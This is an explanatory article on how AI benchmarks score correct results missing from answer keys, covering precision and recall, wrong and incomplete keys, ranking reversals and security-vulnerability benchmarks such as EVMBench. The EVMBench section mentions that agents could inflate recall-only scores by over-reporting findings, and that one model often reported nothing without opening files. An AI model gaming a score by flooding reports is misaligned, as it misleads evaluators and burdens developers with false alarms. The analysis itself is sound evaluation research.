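# How benchmarks score correct AI results that are missing from the answer key

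## What an answer key is and how a correct result can fall outside it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Most benchmarks rely on an answer key: reference answers, labels or a list of known findings that people or programs prepared beforehand. Grading means comparing the system's output with the key, so the score measures agreement with the key. On an easy test with a careful key, the results that match the key are nearly always the correct ones. But if the key has a gap or a mistake, a system can lose marks for a correct result.

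### From an output to a score

The simplest case is a question with one answer. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, stores one number per problem. A scoring program compares the final number in the system's answer with the stored one, and the score is the share of problems where they match. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used this kind of exact matching for at least part of the test. In 17.1%, a second language model judged some of the answers, and in 13.0%, people rated them.

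Other tasks require a list of findings, such as the security flaws in a web application or the mistakes in a manuscript, and the system isn't told how many there are. The grader then has to pair each reported finding with an entry in the key. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this for systems that probe software for weaknesses. The key is a file with one entry per known vulnerability. A language model compares every reported finding with every entry and notes all the plausible matches. A matching algorithm then chooses the one-to-one pairing that credits as many entries as possible, so reporting the same flaw twice gets no extra credit. Much depends on how the entries are worded. A vague entry matches anything of the same general type, while a very specific one can exclude a valid report that reached the flaw by another route.

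After the pairing, a finding that matches an entry counts as a true positive. An unmatched finding, one that corresponds to no entry, counts as a false positive, and an entry that no finding matched is a false negative. Two ratios summarise the result. Both come from research on search engines, and the textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) gives the standard definitions, along with a combined measure called F1:

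- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the key lists ten flaws in a program and a system reports eight, six of which match. That makes six true positives, two false positives and four false negatives. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 67%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. The textbook's reason for preferring it to an ordinary average is that a search engine can always reach 100% recall by returning every document, which guarantees an average of at least 50%. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, returning every document gives an F1 of 0.02%.

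### Incomplete keys, wrong keys and grader errors

Now suppose someone checks the two unmatched reports in the example and finds that both flaws are real. These flaws are unlisted correct findings. The system's true precision is therefore 100%, and if the program has no other flaws, the system's recall is 8 out of 12 and its F1 is 80%. Every entry in the key was correct, but the key was incomplete. Its coverage, the share of all true findings that it contains, was 10 out of 12.

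This has happened with LAVA-M, a test for fuzzing tools, which find bugs by feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. The makers of LAVA-M inserted bugs into a set of programs but listed only the ones they could trigger themselves. *Angora* (2018), which introduced a fuzzer of that name, reports that the tool found all the listed bugs in three of the programs and most of those in a fourth. It also found 103 inserted bugs that the makers had left off the list.

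A question with a single expected answer can also have an incomplete key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from three reading-comprehension tests and found problems with up to 30% of the questions, largely because the questions were so open that nobody could list every acceptable reply. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Opus 4.5 had failed a flight-booking problem as the test was written, although it had found a better solution for the customer.

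A wrong key, in which an entry is itself false, is a different fault. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to a case. In one of them, RuleArena Tax, the system calculates how much tax somebody owes or gets back. One case uses a form that requires subtracting line 21 from line 18 and entering zero if the result is zero or less. The subtraction gives 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, so the correct entry is zero. The program that generated the reference answers omitted the zero rule and carried −1,090 forward. After adding $703 from other lines, the correct answer is $703 owed, but the key listed a refund of $387, so a model that followed the form and answered $703 got no credit.

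Restoring the floor changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai then rescored the recorded responses of three models. Accepted answers rose from 241 to 261 for OpenAI's GPT6 Luna, from 209 to 224 for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and from 195 to 220 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. One Haiku answer was no longer accepted. It had matched the faulty reference only because other steps in its calculation happened to compensate.

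An entry can also be wrong because its question has no single right answer. PolicyGuardBench, another benchmark in the audit, tests whether a system can tell if a recorded series of actions broke a given policy. Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels in its stricter test set, covering 143 of 11,545 records. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with the key at least 61 times.

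In a grader error, the key and the model's answer are both correct, but the grader fails to match them. The clearest example in the audit is a set of 96 tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. Its scoring program deletes decimal points from answers. For one question, the key gives $259,487 and a model answered $259,487.13, which the program read as 25,948,713 and rejected, although the rules allow a difference of about 10%. The scoring formula also gives no credit for a correct answer of zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults, each of the three models went from 8 or 9 accepted answers to between 87 and 91. In physics, according to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), grader errors come mainly from rule-based programs that fail to recognize an equivalent formula or a different convention.

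These faults are sometimes hard to tell apart. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of a test for data-engineering agents, describes a column that the task defines only as "The GNP growth rate of the country." The agent computed 0.0441 for Aruba, while the key had 4.41, and all 178 values differed by exactly a factor of 100. It is more natural to blame the key, because the task didn't specify whether to use a fraction or a percentage, though one could also blame the grader for not recognising a percentage written as a fraction.

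Answer keys and graders also accept wrong results. TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, includes a task in which the agent must tell managers what their equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai gave the evaluator messages with the right totals but the wrong conclusion about the budget, and it awarded full marks. In a scheduling task from WorkArena++, the instructions allow a gap of at most one hour between requests, but the checking program allows 24 hours. A thorough correction can therefore lower some scores as well as raise others.

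Wrong reference answers also cause errors when a benchmark gives them to models as facts in later tasks. OpenExempt, a test on bankruptcy law, gives models some of its own reference amounts as solved steps. Xiao and Cai tested the effect of this on 69 cases, adding assumptions that settled the correct result. With the published amounts, Haiku answered 50 cases correctly, and the other two models answered 66 and 65. Without any amounts, all three models answered all 69 correctly.

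The audit provides better evidence of the existence and effects of such faults than of how common they are. Xiao and Cai hand-picked the benchmarks, closely read only selected cases in some of them, and used language models rather than tax or legal experts to help with that reading.

### Where keys come from

Most benchmarks draw their tasks from several sources. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% used tasks that their creators wrote by hand, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing material, and 31.2% used tasks that a language model generated. Reusing data saves labour, but mistakes in the earlier benchmark carry over to the new one.

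Exam questions come with official answers, but parts of the questions can be lost when they are added to a benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues found a question in the high-school mathematics part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that begins "A curve is given parametrically by the equations" and then goes straight to the answer options without giving the equations. Questions written specifically for a benchmark can also be faulty. One problem in SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic exercises, states that you had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags you have, but the answer key gives 2. For the reading test SQuAD2.0, workers had to write questions that the passage could not answer, and one of them seems to have just changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question, producing "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

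Experts make fewer such mistakes, but an expert's list is rarely complete. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another human reviewer of the same paper raised. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were not raised by any human reviewer. An answer key made from the human reviews would count all of those points as false positives, even the sound ones.

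Keys for security tests often come from past audits or public records. EVMBench, as *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes it, covers smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Its key consists of 120 vulnerabilities from 40 code repositories on Code4rena, a platform where auditors compete to find flaws. The detection test measures only recall, so reporting a real flaw that the auditors missed doesn't change a system's score. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) builds its key from OSV, a public database that can list a flaw only after someone has found and reported it. The paper therefore calls reports outside the key "ground-truth-relative" false positives and notes that they are not necessarily incorrect. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) uses the findings of an existing scanner, Snyk Code, as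 its reference set. Its F1 score measures how closely a model's findings match that scanner's, and the paper warns against reading it as accuracy.

Planting errors deliberately gives a benchmark known errors to score against, but the answer key still omits defects the material already had. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had a language model plant 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, which other models then reviewed. If a reviewer correctly reports one of the original defects, the report counts as a false positive. *Magma* (2020), a fuzzing benchmark that inserts bugs into real programs, handles this problem more carefully. It leaves crashes from unknown bugs out of its scores, and its maintainers can add those bugs to the benchmark once they have traced the cause by hand.

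### From a small correction to most of the remaining errors

Answer keys were incomplete before language models existed. From 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran yearly comparisons of search engines on document collections too large for anyone to read. Its assessors judged only the documents that at least one participating system had ranked near the top, so a relevant document that no system had ranked near the top was never judged.

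*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the best-known count of wrong entries. It covers ten standard test sets of images, text and audio. The researchers used an algorithm to flag items whose labels looked doubtful based on a trained model's predictions. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged item, or each one in a sample for the largest sets. If fewer than three of the five agreed with the original label, the researchers counted it as an error. About half of the flagged items failed this check. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches.

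The count for ImageNet, an influential image test, was 2,916 label errors in 50,000 images, or nearly 6%. Only about half of these images had a clear replacement label. In 597 of them, most workers saw both of the objects they were asked about. The true error rate is probably much higher. Experts found label problems in about 16% of the images they checked that the algorithm had not flagged, which brought the estimate for the whole set closer to 20%.

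Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet before and after removing the labelling errors, and the overall ranking hardly changed. On the mislabelled images alone, however, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. One explanation the researchers offer is that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes.

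Systems now make fewer real errors, so mistakes in the key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Suppose 3% of a test's key is wrong and a system answers those items correctly. If the system scores 70%, the key accounts for one in ten of its apparent errors. If it scores 95%, the key accounts for three in five. Vendrow and colleagues found a similar proportion when they cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks. On most of them, faulty questions and labels explained more than half of the models' failures. On GSM8K, faulty items were more common than the errors reported for leading models. The cleaning also exposed real mistakes on simple questions, which people had been dismissing as noise in the key, and on most of the cleaned tests no model reached 100%. A few marks can also determine whether a test is still useful. Princeton researchers declared their benchmark *CORE-Bench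 Hard* solved after Opus 4.5 did far better with new supporting software and they had corrected a few grading errors by hand.

When each question on a test has one answer, enough work can produce an accurate answer key. Conde and colleagues argue that for open-ended lists, it is often impossible to know the full set of true findings in advance. One of their test applications, xben-090, began as a challenge with the single goal of breaking in and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Security researchers catalogued 20 vulnerabilities in it over several rounds of experiments.

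## How gaps and errors in the key change scores and rankings

An incomplete key lowers the scores of thorough systems most, because they report the most findings that aren't in it. For example, a program might have ten real flaws, of which the key lists six. System A reports five flaws, all of them listed. System B reports the same five, plus four real flaws that the key lacks and one that doesn't exist.

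Against the key, both systems have a recall of 5/6, or 83%. A's precision is 5/5, but B's is only 5/10, since the grader counts its four unlisted correct findings as false positives. Against all ten flaws, A still has perfect precision but a recall of only 5/10, while B has 9/10 on both. The ranking reverses:

| | Reported | Measured F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 listed flaws | 0.91 | 0.67 |
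| System B | 5 listed, 4 unlisted, 1 false | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| A perfect report | 6 listed, 4 unlisted | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Even a perfect report would score well below A. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the sum of the number of reports and the number of key entries, so each unmatched report adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, whether or not it is true. A benchmark that measures only recall, like EVMBench, would give A and B the same score and would not penalize B for its false report.

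Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, found many objects missing from the answer key for KITTI, a set of street scenes for testing programs that draw a box around each object in a picture. The original key had 39,597 objects. The new key, which many annotators built up in several rounds, has 63,348. The researchers scored six detectors against both keys using average precision, which summarises precision across different levels of recall. Three detectors fine-tuned for this kind of data scored between 65.3 and 78.5 on the original key but about 27 on the new one. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that can look for any named object, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. This was probably because it had been finding objects that the old key lacked, while the fine-tuned models had adapted to how that key was labelled.

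Part of this reversal comes from a rule change, because the new key also covers regions that KITTI's makers had marked as "don't care". Many of the added objects are also small or doubtful. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed reduces the number missing from 22,710 to 961. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the new key has 40% more objects, yet no detector moved by more than one place in the ranking.

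### Questions with one answer

For questions with one answer, three numbers determine the score. Let e be the share of questions whose key is wrong, a the system's accuracy on the other questions, and q the chance that its answer matches a wrong key. The soundly keyed questions make up 1 − e of the test and contribute (1 − e)a to the score. The others contribute eq. Together:

measured score = (1 − e)a + eq

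A system that is always right has a = 1 and q = 0, assuming that a wrong key never accepts the right answer. Its score is therefore 1 − e, or 95% if 5% of the keys are wrong. A less accurate system can score higher if it matches enough of the wrong keys. For example, a system that answers 98% of the correctly keyed questions right and has a 50% chance of matching a wrong key scores 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 95.6%. In this example, any q above 38% would put it ahead of the system that is always right.

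Wrong keys matter most when scores are high. Suppose 5% of questions have a wrong key (e = 0.05), and a system answers 95% of the other questions correctly (a = 0.95) and never matches a wrong key (q = 0). It scores 90.25%, and the other 9.75% of its answers are marked wrong. Of those 9.75 points, 4.75 are mistakes on correctly keyed questions and 5 are answers to wrongly keyed ones. If the system is also right on 95% of the wrongly keyed questions, about half of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. For a system with 99% accuracy on both groups of questions, the share would be 83%.

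Cormack and Kołcz noted in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that the best spam filters already had lower error rates than labels from users or outside reviewers.

Knowing e gives only a range for a system's real accuracy, because q can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If 5% of the keys are wrong and a system scores 90%, its accuracy on the questions with correct keys could be from 89.5% to 94.7%. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds of this kind for cases where the labeller's and the classifier's mistakes are related.

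### When rankings survive

Benchmark makers sometimes argue that errors in the key don't matter for comparisons. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*. Their benchmark has 57,750 engineering questions, with reference answers written by OpenAI's language model GPT-5 Mini. The researchers acknowledge that people have not verified these answers. Their first defence is that systematic errors "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings."

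The formula gives the condition for this. Subtracting one system's score from another's gives:

measured lead = (1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(q₁ − q₂)

If two systems match wrong keys equally often, the more accurate one still ranks first, but its measured lead is smaller than its real lead on questions with correct keys. The order reverses if the less accurate system matches wrong keys more often by a margin greater than (1 − e)/e times its deficit in accuracy, where e is the share of keys that are wrong. With 5% wrong keys, that multiple is 19, so a system one point behind in accuracy would need to match wrong keys over 19 points more often to rank first. With 37% wrong keys, a margin of about 1.7 points is enough.

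Random errors in the key are fairly harmless. Suppose each question has four options and a wrong key names one of the three incorrect options at random. A system with accuracy a matches a wrong key with probability (1 − a)/3. Better systems therefore match wrong keys less often, but they still get higher total scores as long as fewer than 75% of the keys are wrong. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that accuracy is also robust in the more general case where the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class.

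Simulations give similar results. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, flipped grading labels at random 1,000 times. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 means an identical order. As the paper notes, this does not rule out systematic bias.

The main worry with the engineering benchmark is systematic bias, because GPT-5 Mini wrote the answer key. Three judge models compared each answer with the key and scored it from 1 to 5. GPT-5 came first with an average of 4.48, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31. GPT-5 may well be the best of the seven models tested, but it is also the one most likely to share GPT-5 Mini's mistakes. OpenAI made both of these models and one of the judges, which makes it hard to accept Naser and colleagues' reply that the key's author, the tested models and the judges share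 no training pipeline.

They also estimate that at most 1.7% of the reference answers are wrong, because the leading models scored 3.0 or lower on only that share of questions. But if those models make the same mistake as the key, they score high and the question isn't counted. If the 1.7% estimate is right, GPT-5 would still rank first, because even a four-point advantage on every faulty question would add only 0.07 to its average, and it leads by 0.17. Faulty answers could explain the whole lead if they made up 8.5% of the test and GPT-5 scored two points higher on them. Without an expert check of the answers, we can't tell which percentage is closer to the true error rate.

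### Text-to-SQL, where the order changed

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear counterexample to the claim about rankings. The researchers studied BIRD, which tests whether a system can turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The grader runs the system's query and the reference query and compares the results. The researchers drew 100 questions at random and corrected 48 of them, usually in the reference query but often in the question or background information as well. They then ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions.

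The systems moved five places on average and up to nine. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, and it went from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.32.

The faulty questions had helped some systems much more than others. Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL each lost credit on 14 questions after the corrections, while MAC-SQL lost credit on only three and climbed from 14th to fifth. Some of the answers that lost credit had repeated the annotators' mistakes. Annotators had often left out the keyword DISTINCT when counting, so duplicates were counted more than once. SFT CodeS-15B lost credit on two answers because it had done the same.

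Other losses have different causes. Jin and colleagues also reworded ambiguous questions, and in six cases they changed the data because a wrong query happened to return the right result. A correct query can match a faulty reference by the same kind of coincidence, which helps explain how CHESS originally scored 62% when 48 faulty questions would cap the score at 52% if q were zero. With only 100 questions, each is worth one percentage point, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

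*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) examines all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set and estimates that about 37% have faulty keys. It then calculates how large a lead must be to be reliable despite these errors. Correcting one key can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions, when one system gains a mark and the other loses one. If correcting each of 564 faulty keys moved the gap by two questions in a random direction, the gap would have a standard deviation of 2 × √564 / 1,534, or 3.1 percentage points. A lead would then need to be at least 5.09 points to be reliable at the 95% level. The top system's lead over each of the next 20 is smaller than that.

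This threshold is probably too high for purely random errors, because many corrections would affect both systems in the same way. But if one system consistently matches wrong keys more often than another, a longer test won't average out the effect.

On other tests, corrections have changed the rankings much less. The order stayed the same on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and nearly the same for the 34 classifiers that Northcutt and colleagues compared on ImageNet. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that removing badly written questions from 12 multiple-choice tests shifted the rankings of ten language models by up to two places, more than random sampling would explain.

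Rankings can change substantially even when few questions are invalid. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid, and that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards.

### Why the hardest questions collect wrong keys

When models get nearly everything right, benchmark makers often build a harder test by keeping only the questions that current models fail. This also keeps questions with wrong keys. In the earlier example, where 5% of keys are wrong and the model is 95% accurate, about half of the questions it fails have wrong keys. If a second model is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, questions with correct keys that both models answer wrongly make up only 0.24% of the total, so about 95% of the questions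 that both fail have wrong keys. The effect is weaker in practice because real models tend to struggle with the same questions.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The study's main standard of truth is the relabelling in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), for which annotators drew a box around each noticeable object. Guo counted a label as wrong if it matched none of the boxed objects, and simulated different ways of screening the images with 103 public classifiers:

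| Images kept | Share of all images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 model fails | about 25% | 28% |
| Four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 models in the main group fail | 3.8% | 61% |

The share of wrong labels rises because correctly labelled images drop out faster. Based on the last row, about 21% of the mislabelled images survived the strictest screen, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Such a screen is meant to find images with a single, correctly labelled object where no model named anything in the picture, but only 11% of the survivors were of this kind. Under an older relabelling, the share of wrong labels among the survivors was even higher, at 69%.

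Each time the number of survivors halved, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. The pattern also held, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points, for two groups of classifiers that Guo had kept out of the original calculation. Other image sets fit less well. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, has wrong labels on only 0.8% of its test images. The strictest screens left 13 to 36 test images, and about half of those were mislabelled, more than the ImageNet pattern predicts.

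Benchmarks built from images that models got wrong differ in how many errors their answer keys contain. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a model called CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet, and 32% of those images have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but its error rate appears to be much lower. One annotator labelled a sample without seeing any model's answers and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 images that could be decided, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself.

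The difference may come from how ImageNet-A's images were selected. The classifier could pick from only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet, few images remained, but only 24.1% of them had wrong labels, compared with a predicted 60.4%. The restriction removed images without concentrating the errors. People also selected clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A, which probably removed some bad labels.

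The effect of correcting ImageNet-Hard on scores depends on whether the old labels still count. When Guo accepted the new classes alongside the old labels, the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet half rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the new classes, on images that contained one, raised it by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model gained credit for correct answers but lost credit for answers that had matched wrong labels. Under this stricter scoring, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Rankings can therefore stay nearly the same even when almost a third of the images have no correct label, provided the models match wrong labels at similar rates.

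Hand-checking the images that most classifiers get wrong leaves a much smaller test that is still hard. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers failed on each of 5,735 ImageNet images. The two relabellings agreed that 444 of these images showed only the labelled object. Thirty-six models not used in the screening scored 22% on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444.

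## Security tests that match reported vulnerabilities against a known list

Unlike an ImageNet picture, which has one label to check, a program can contain any number of security flaws, including some that nobody has listed. Whether a system gets credit for finding unlisted flaws depends on how evaluators compare its report with the list and what they do with findings that don't match.

### From code to a score

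EVMBench, which OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, follows the usual procedure. In its detection test, a language-model agent receives the code of a smart-contract project in a sealed environment without internet access. The agent can open any file and writes an audit report, which a second model, GPT-5, then judges. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* describes how the judge receives the report and the description of a listed vulnerability, then decides whether the report contains that vulnerability. The score is the share of listed vulnerabilities that the judge accepts as reported.

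The judge therefore takes each flaw in the key and checks whether the agent's report describes it. If an agent describes eight flaws and five of them are in the key, nobody examines the other three.

Some benchmarks use fixed rules instead of a judge. For *RealVuln* (2026), people labelled each flaw with the lines of code it occupies, its most precise type and other types that a scanner could reasonably give it. In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026) compare only files. A finding from LLMVD.js, their system for detecting flaws in JavaScript packages, matches if it names a file that the benchmark lists as vulnerable. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* credits any finding of the right type, wherever it is located.

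Loose rules like these can give credit for the wrong finding. If only the file has to match, and a file has two flaws but the key lists one, a report of the unlisted one can count as a match. If only the type has to match, a system can get credit for pointing to the wrong part of the program. Snyk's researchers say a stricter rule would probably lower the models' scores.

A model judge sometimes fails to recognise a known flaw when it is described in unfamiliar words. For *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. The judge had rejected the other two, although they matched the known flaw. Without the students' check, these grader errors would look like false reports.

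*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* found no cases in which EVMBench's judge rejected a correct description of a listed flaw. GPT-5 made small changes to the key's own descriptions, and the judge accepted all 120 versions that still identified the right flaw. This was easier than judging an agent's description of the same flaw, which may differ far more from the key. The paper also tested 120 versions altered so that they no longer identified the flaw. As judge, GPT-5 wrongly accepted three of them, and two newer models wrongly accepted one each.

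People can also do the matching. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) is a study of how AI systems review the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Its two human judges could count a listed concern as found only if they could quote a passage of the AI review that raised it. For *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two of the researchers searched each report for terms such as file names and the type of flaw, then read the passages that came up. They also counted all the findings in each report, so readers can see how much a system had to report to hit the known flaw.

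### Leaving unmatched findings out of the score

When an agent reports vulnerabilities that aren't on the known list, evaluators can leave them out of the score, count them as false, publish how many there are, or check them. EVMbench leaves them out. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) explains that the company has no reliable way to tell whether these additional findings are real flaws that the human auditors missed or false positives.

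This scoring doesn't penalize false reports, so an agent that lists every suspicious function will do at least as well as one that lists only the flaws it has good evidence for. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* warns that agents could score well by over-reporting, and gives the example of an agent that reports 20 findings, only three of them real. Sorting through the findings could take more work than the agent saves.

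There is little sign that the agents in OpenAI's own tests over-reported issues. The company instead says that an agent sometimes stopped after finding a single issue. But anyone who wants a higher score on such a test has a good reason to make an agent report more.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, also measure only recall. They built their key from incident records at Airbnb, where both work. The records cover flaws that outside researchers, hired testers and the company's own engineers reported and the company then fixed. In one test, an agent reviews the code change that introduced the flaw. In the other, it searches the whole code base from just before the fix. Before a flaw was used in the second test, a model had to detect it in the code from before the fix and not in the code from after it. This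 check helps confirm that the entries are real, but it can't find flaws that are missing from the key.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri call their key "incomplete by construction" because it contains only reported and confirmed flaws. They therefore don't treat an unmatched finding as evidence of a false positive. They acknowledge that this leaves precision unmeasured, along with the number and quality of the additional findings.

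Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 found the known flaw in 71% of the 49 code bases. In nine of the others, where it missed the flaw, it still reported an average of five problems each. In one case, the record described a leak of private messages through one part of a service, while Sonnet reported eight findings about missing permission checks in five related parts. The researchers say that all of these could be genuine, and later say Sonnet found "multiple real vulnerabilities" in most such cases. But they don't report checking the findings, so the later claim goes beyond their evidence.

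Recall also doesn't increase when an agent avoids false alarms. In the code-change test, the agents were told to prefer missing a theoretical issue over producing noise. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, found only 17.5% of the known flaws and reported nothing in 90% of the cases it missed. Some of this silence may have spared developers false alarms. But in 12 of the 40 cases Opus did not open any files, which looks more like a failure to investigate than caution.

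### Counting unmatched findings as false

If a benchmark counts unmatched findings as false, flooding a report with them lowers its precision. The effect is clear in two benchmarks that publish both recall and precision, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* and *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *AACR-Bench* tests code review, in which a system comments on a proposed change to a program. The table compares two systems on each benchmark.

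| Benchmark | System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* | Claude Opus 4.6, medium effort | 68.0% | 91.5% | 75.4% |
| *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* | Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 81.3% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| *AACR-Bench* | Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an agent | 10.1% | 39.9% | 16.1% |
| *AACR-Bench* | GPT-5.2, given related code by a search tool | 47.2% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

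In each benchmark, the system with the higher recall has the lower F1. The gap in AACR-Bench is mostly due to the number of comments, since GPT-5.2 averaged 2.47 per patch and Claude averaged 0.09. A recall-only test would rank GPT-5.2 far ahead, even though about 14 of every 15 of its comments matched nothing in the key.

But this scoring rewards a system for reporting only what the answer key is likely to list. In Snyk's benchmark, the key lists what the company's own scanner reports. A model loses precision when it finds a flaw the scanner missed and loses recall when it correctly ignores one of the scanner's false alarms, which is why the researchers call their F1 a measure of agreement.

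Two unmatched findings are scored the same way, although one is false and the other is probably real. Both report SQL injection, a flaw that lets a user's input change a database command. In one small application, the flagged function only prints the command and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. In another, the program inserts an identifier directly into a working database command, and the researchers think their scanner probably missed a real flaw.

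Repeating the test doesn't separate them either. Five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models each examined every application five times, and all 25 runs on each application produced the report in question. Many other reports were less consistent. Of 161 distinct unmatched findings, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs and 22 appeared in all five, while 134 of the 158 matched findings appeared every time. A finding that appears in only some runs may deserve less trust, but a model can also make the same mistake consistently.

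### Publishing the unmatched share

Ni and colleagues chose not to decide whether the unmatched reports from LLMVD.js were true, because the benchmark labels may not be exhaustive. Across two public collections of vulnerable packages, 24.8% of the findings from the first stage of LLMVD.js pointed to files that the answer key didn't list. The researchers publish this figure alongside the share of listed vulnerable files for which the system reported nothing, which was 6.1%.

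A second stage reads the code again and discards findings that seem impossible to exploit. It lowered the unmatched share only slightly, to 23.3%, and raised the share of listed files without a report to 7.6%. The drop may have been small because the second stage is a weak filter, or because many of the unmatched findings are at least plausible. Ni and colleagues attribute the unmatched findings to both gaps in the labels and the system's tendency to report too much, but don't say how much each contributes.

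Publishing the two shares makes a flood of reports visible without labeling a correct discovery as an error. But two systems can have the same unmatched share even if one found a dozen new flaws and the other invented a dozen.

*SWE-PRBench* (2026), another code-review benchmark, uses a model judge to try to separate these cases. The judge labels a comment "confirmed" if a human reviewer raised the same issue, "plausible" if it is factually correct about the visible code but missing from the key, and "fabricated" if it is false or refers to code that the system wasn't given. Plausible comments don't count as hallucinations, so correct comments aren't penalized for being missing from the key. But factual correctness is a low standard for comments that a developer has to read, and a system can fill a review with true but trivial remarks with little penalty.

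Benchmarks can also make rejections more informative by labelling safe code. *RealVuln* records whether each piece of labelled code is vulnerable and why. If a system reports a flaw in code that a reviewer has marked as safe, the label gives a specific reason to call the report false. If the code has no label, the report could be true or false.

### Wrong entries in EVMBench

The approaches so far assume that the listed vulnerabilities are real. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, disputed this for EVMBench two weeks after the benchmark's release. OpenZeppelin reviewed only part of the key, choosing audits from after August 2025 because the tested models were less likely to have seen those reports in training. It concluded that at least four vulnerabilities listed as high-severity were invalid because the described attacks don't work.

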